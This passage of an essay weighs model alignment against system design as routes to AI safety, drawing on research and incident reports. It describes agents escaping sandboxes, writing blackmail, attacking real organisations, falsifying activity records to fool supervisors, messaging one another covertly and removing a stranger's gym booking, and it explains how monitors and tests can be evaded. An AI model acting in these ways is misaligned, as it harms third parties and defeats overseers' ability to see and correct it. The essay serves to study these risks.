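*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) is less encouraging. Lindsey, who works on interpretability at Anthropic, writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Both accounts can be right, since Kutasov and colleagues tried many kinds of training and found a few that carried over, mostly in experiments on smaller models. They don't fully understand why those few worked, and they don't believe these methods would stop a model from learning to game its rewards if other parts of its training encouraged that.

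Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that two models given identical alignment training could end up with different values, depending on which description of their intended behaviour they studied beforehand. A developer therefore can't assume that a method that worked on one model will work on the next.

### What interpretability can reveal

A model's internal state is a long list of numbers, called activations, and interpretability researchers try to work out what those numbers represent. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe activations in words and another to rebuild the activations from the description alone. The second copy can succeed only if the description contains information about the activations.

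In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, researchers used this method to find cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. The training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true, so the researchers checked their findings with other methods.

Such methods matter more as models write down less of their reasoning. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than an earlier model's. Someone who supervises such an agent by reading its reasoning will miss more of what led to its actions, however carefully they read.

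Interpretability research is still far from fully explaining how a model works. Lindsey's team has shifted from that long-term goal towards research that could help with safety within about 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar shift by Google DeepMind's team.

The practical results are mixed. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested whether individual neurons, the small computing units inside a model, could detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than a keyword search but worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Shone and Dunlap also tested methods for making a model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge, and most seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. Someone who tests a model only by asking it questions could easily miss the difference.

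### A new model or a new team

Anthropic ran a safety test in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep an AI agent away from other systems. Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, and Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1%, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026). *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) also reports the improvement. In the same test, changing the model cut the rate more than twelvefold.

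Srinivasan and colleagues made the reverse comparison in their sepsis experiment. When both used Mythos Preview, a team's safety score was about 59 percentage points lower than a single agent's.

Although 59 points is a bigger change than 36, this doesn't show that organisation matters more, because the two figures measure different things. The sandbox figure counts scenarios in which an agent crossed a boundary, while the sepsis figure counts patients whom a program failed to identify. The researchers also set how hard each test was. Both models might have scored close to zero in an intact sandbox, and the team might have done much better with a budget large enough to treat every septic patient. Neither figure measures the most that a change of its kind could achieve.

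Even within one test, the effect of changing the model depends on the checks around it. Suppose that each use of outside files does harm unless a check stops it. With no check, switching from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.2 lowers the harm rate by about 36 points. With a check that stops 90% of cases, the switch lowers it by less than four points, from 3.9% to 0.3%. On the same assumption, adding a check that stopped 92% of Mythos 5's attempts would have reduced harm as much as replacing the model.

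The effect of how work is organised likewise depends on the model, since Sonnet 4.6 lost only about one point by working in a team. A company deciding which change to make first would need to test the old and new models under both the old and new arrangements, on its own work.

### The argument that safety belongs to the system

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take the system view in their 2024 essay, *AI safety is not a model property*. They argue that whether an output does harm often depends on information the model doesn't have. For example, when someone asks a model for help with a persuasive email, the request doesn't show whether the email will be used for marketing or to steal passwords. Refusing every such request would mostly turn away honest people. An email scanner is better able to prevent the harm because it can examine the link or attachment that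 makes the message dangerous.

Developers already accept part of this argument. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two products use the same underlying model. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is available to everyone, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos. Treating the two products differently would make little sense if safety depended on the model alone.

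Recent incidents also involved more than the model. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, sorted the problems behind several of these incidents into ten types. They placed two types mainly in the model, five mainly in the system around it and three in both. These counts depend on how finely one divides the problems, and most of the incidents happened in unusual cybersecurity tests.

One incident in their list came from everyday use. An Australian man was fourth on the waitlist for a gym class and asked an AI agent if it could improve his position. The agent discovered that the booking system didn't check who was cancelling a reservation, and it removed the person at the front of the waitlist. The man told it to reverse this, but it couldn't. A model that asked before affecting someone else would have prevented the harm, and so would a booking system that protected other people's reservations.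 Fixing the booking system would also have stopped any other agent, or a person, from doing the same thing.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is weaker when the model has enough context to identify what is happening. An agent that reads a company's files and carries out a whole plan has far more context than a chatbot that helps with one email. In the blackmail scenarios, some models wrote that what they were about to do could count as blackmail and then did it anyway.

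A model's judgement can also be the last safeguard when the system fails. Lu and Bengio describe three cybersecurity tests in which a configuration error left Claude agents connected to the internet, though their instructions said they were in a simulation. The agents broke into real organisations' systems. An older model continued after recognising that its target was probably real, while a newer one stopped. The configuration error alone can't explain this difference, though other differences between the incidents may have contributed.

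In *The Conscience Fallacy*, Singhal (2026) makes a broader argument about responsibility. A model's judgement comes from the people who produced its training data, ranked its answers and wrote its principles, while others set the thresholds that determine which safeguards it needs. The "conscience fallacy" is the belief that a system is safe because someone has installed a conscience in its most visible part. A model with a conscience still has only the information it receives, so it can't establish a customer's real purpose or follow what other software does with its output.

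Singhal also worries that if people say the model "went rogue" after a failure, the developer is likely to respond with more training or a tighter threshold, and nobody will examine who gave the model its access or its goal. This reverses Elish's moral crumple zone, since the machine is blamed and the people behind it are protected. Singhal proposes that incident reports record who made the decisions as well as what the model did.

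The definition of safety is also in dispute. Singhal follows an international standard that defines safety as freedom from risk that isn't tolerable, judged by society's values. AI developers mostly write their own thresholds and decide for themselves whether they have met them, which Singhal considers closer to security, meaning the enforcement of an owner's rules. This distinction is little evidence of how much harm the safeguards prevent, which Singhal leaves as an open question. Singhal accepts that safeguards in the model are necessary.

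Developers also probably don't rely on a model's conscience alone. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) claims that its models are unlikely to have dangerous hidden tendencies, and that monitoring, sandboxes and code review should limit the damage if they do. Singhal's point about who judges the result still stands, because a developer that decides how much risk is acceptable is partly deciding for people who never agreed to bear it.

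### The argument for fixing the model

Copies of a model share its flaws, whereas in most institutions several people handle an important decision and can catch each other's mistakes. Singhal points out that a badly written training guideline can affect every copy at once. Fixing the model therefore helps everyone who uses the new version, including small firms that would never redesign anyone's job.

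This is a good reason to work on the model, but a faulty fix would spread just as widely. Shared flaws are also a reason for checks that don't depend on the same model, and Singhal uses these flaws to argue for looking beyond the model.

Another argument for the model view is that people can't check work beyond their skill, as the experiments on AI advice suggest. Giving them more time or authority won't fix this, so the AI has to get the work right without relying on a checker.

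Training a model also requires somebody to tell good behaviour from bad. Kutasov and colleagues tried selecting training examples with the model that Anthropic used to score answers, and this worked even less well than selecting them for correct behaviour. They think the scoring model was poor at judging what behaviour was appropriate in those scenarios. A developer whose raters can't judge an answer may reward the wrong one and so train the mistake into the model.

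A well-defined failure is much easier to fix. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents search for training methods to reduce ten failures, such as deception and flattery. The best methods reduced the failures and still worked on a benchmark the agents hadn't used and on models up to 4.7 times as large. They also beat the methods of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. But the agents could measure success on public benchmarks. Chen and colleagues cite a warning that automated research is riskier where its results depend on human judgement, because people may not notice errors.

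Some changes to the division of work avoid the skill problem. For example, if a rule prevents an agent from sending money or altering live data, nobody has to judge its reasons for trying. But such limits can't make the agent's answers correct, so they do much less to prevent a wrong diagnosis than a deleted database.

The remaining argument is that competition will eliminate human oversight where it's most expensive. If a human check slows the work down, a company that drops it can undercut one that keeps it. Uber's decision to put one operator in each test car, partly so that it could run more cars, fits this prediction. Using a safer model doesn't put a company at this disadvantage if the model works just as fast.

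However, companies also compete to release models early, which can shorten the time they spend on alignment training and tests. Regulators can require every company to carry out a slow check, as the EU does by requiring two people to confirm a remote identification. Cheaper checks can also work better. Anthropic's automatic classifier blocked far more of the planted dangerous commands than people did, and it interrupted the user less. Competition does the most damage to checks that take a lot of paid time and whose benefits nobody has measured.

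### How each depends on the other

A human role is safe only when the model's tendencies are reasonably well known. Lu and Bengio describe a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Some agents had worked out how to make an activity record show a different command from the one they had run, and about 7% of the agents that investigators examined had tried this on a small scale. Reading activity records is a sensible way to supervise an agent that makes honest mistakes, but it would fail against an agent that falsifies the records, even if the supervisor read every line.

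A system can be designed to depend less on the agent's honesty. Lu and Bengio suggest a monitor that receives copies of the agent's actions and network traffic through a one-way channel, so that the agent can't alter what reaches the monitor. The monitor's designers still need some idea of what the model might do. In the OpenAI case, staff noticed in May that the agents were sending one another messages they weren't supposed to, but didn't recognise how serious this was. Security monitoring didn't trigger a broader investigation until 19 July.

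Developers learn a model's tendencies mainly by testing it, and models increasingly suspect that they are being tested. Anthropic used interpretability tools to look for this in automated audits of Mythos 5.2, and found that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice in 43% of the transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), an outside critique, objects that the company says almost nothing about whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

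The missing information could change which jobs a model is suitable for. Two models could each misbehave in 3% of test scenarios, but never when they suspect a test. If the first suspects a test in 43% of scenarios, it misbehaves in about 5% of the others (3 ÷ 57). If the second suspects a test in 95% of scenarios, it misbehaves in 60% of the others (3 ÷ 5). Only the first might be suitable for a job with light supervision.

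Suspecting a test could also make an agent behave worse. An agent that thinks a target is fictional may attack it more readily, and the agents in the misconfigured tests treated real organisations as part of the exercise. If that is common, a test could overstate how badly a model behaves when it knows the consequences are real. But the agent would still be dangerous whenever it mistook real work for a test. Researchers could estimate the effect by artificially raising or lowering the model's awareness of being tested in the same scenarios, provided they could do so without changing anything else.

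Incidents therefore remain an important source of information about models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs in the UK test. After disclosures about this and other cybersecurity tests, the company raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", according to its *System Card* (2026) for the next model. The models hadn't changed, but the company had become less certain about them. An employer who had given an agent a role because of the earlier rating would have had good reason to reconsider that role.

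Some proposals combine both approaches. Scientist AI, a design by Bengio and others, uses a model trained only to predict what the evidence supports and not rewarded for causing any outcome. Before an agent takes an important action, the predictor estimates the likely harm, and other software permits the action, blocks it or refers it to a person. The training is meant to make the estimates honest, and the division of work lets them affect whether the action goes ahead. Lu and Bengio give no figures on how many harmful actions this would stop. Interpretability could serve as a similar check, without relying on what the agent writes about itself.

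### Cost, speed and reach

The two approaches differ in who can use them. Few employers can retrain a commercial model, though they can choose a different one or move to a newer version. But employers can change an agent's permissions or a checker's workload themselves. Developers also influence the division of work, mainly through default settings. When Anthropic made auto mode the default, it changed the supervisor's job for users at many companies at once.

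| | Changing the model | Changing the division of work |
|---|---|---|
| Who can act | Developer, or an employer who switches models | Employer, or a developer who sets the defaults |
| Speed | Usually weeks or months, then available to all users | Minutes for a permission, much longer for new jobs and training |
| Cost | High for the developer, but shared among many users | Low for technical limits, continuing for human checks |
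| Harms it reaches best | Harmful acts the model can recognise, even where nobody is checking | Irreversible actions, missed handoffs, lost skills and excessive workload |
| Harms it can miss | Bad permissions and badly designed jobs | Errors the checker can't recognise |

Training can be quick, and each method in Chen and colleagues' experiment took about 30 minutes to apply on a single processor, but finding a good method took many attempts. A developer then has to test a large commercial model for side effects before releasing it. Anthropic published its system card for Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 and released Mythos 5.2 ten weeks later. An employer who discovers a dangerous behaviour can't safely leave the agent running while the developer fixes the model, so withdrawing a permission is usually the better first step.

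Human checks take more work as the agent does more. A technical limit adds little work per action, but it can make the agent less useful, and staff may then ask for exceptions until the limit no longer protects much.

Better alignment training wouldn't have slowed the pace of work in Amazon's warehouses or given doctors more practice at examining colons without AI. In both cases the machine could do what its designers wanted and still leave the people around it worse off. Changing how work is divided offers less protection to someone who asks a chatbot for financial advice at home, because they have no colleague to check the answer and no employer to redesign the task. They depend mostly on the developer and on whatever the law requires of it.
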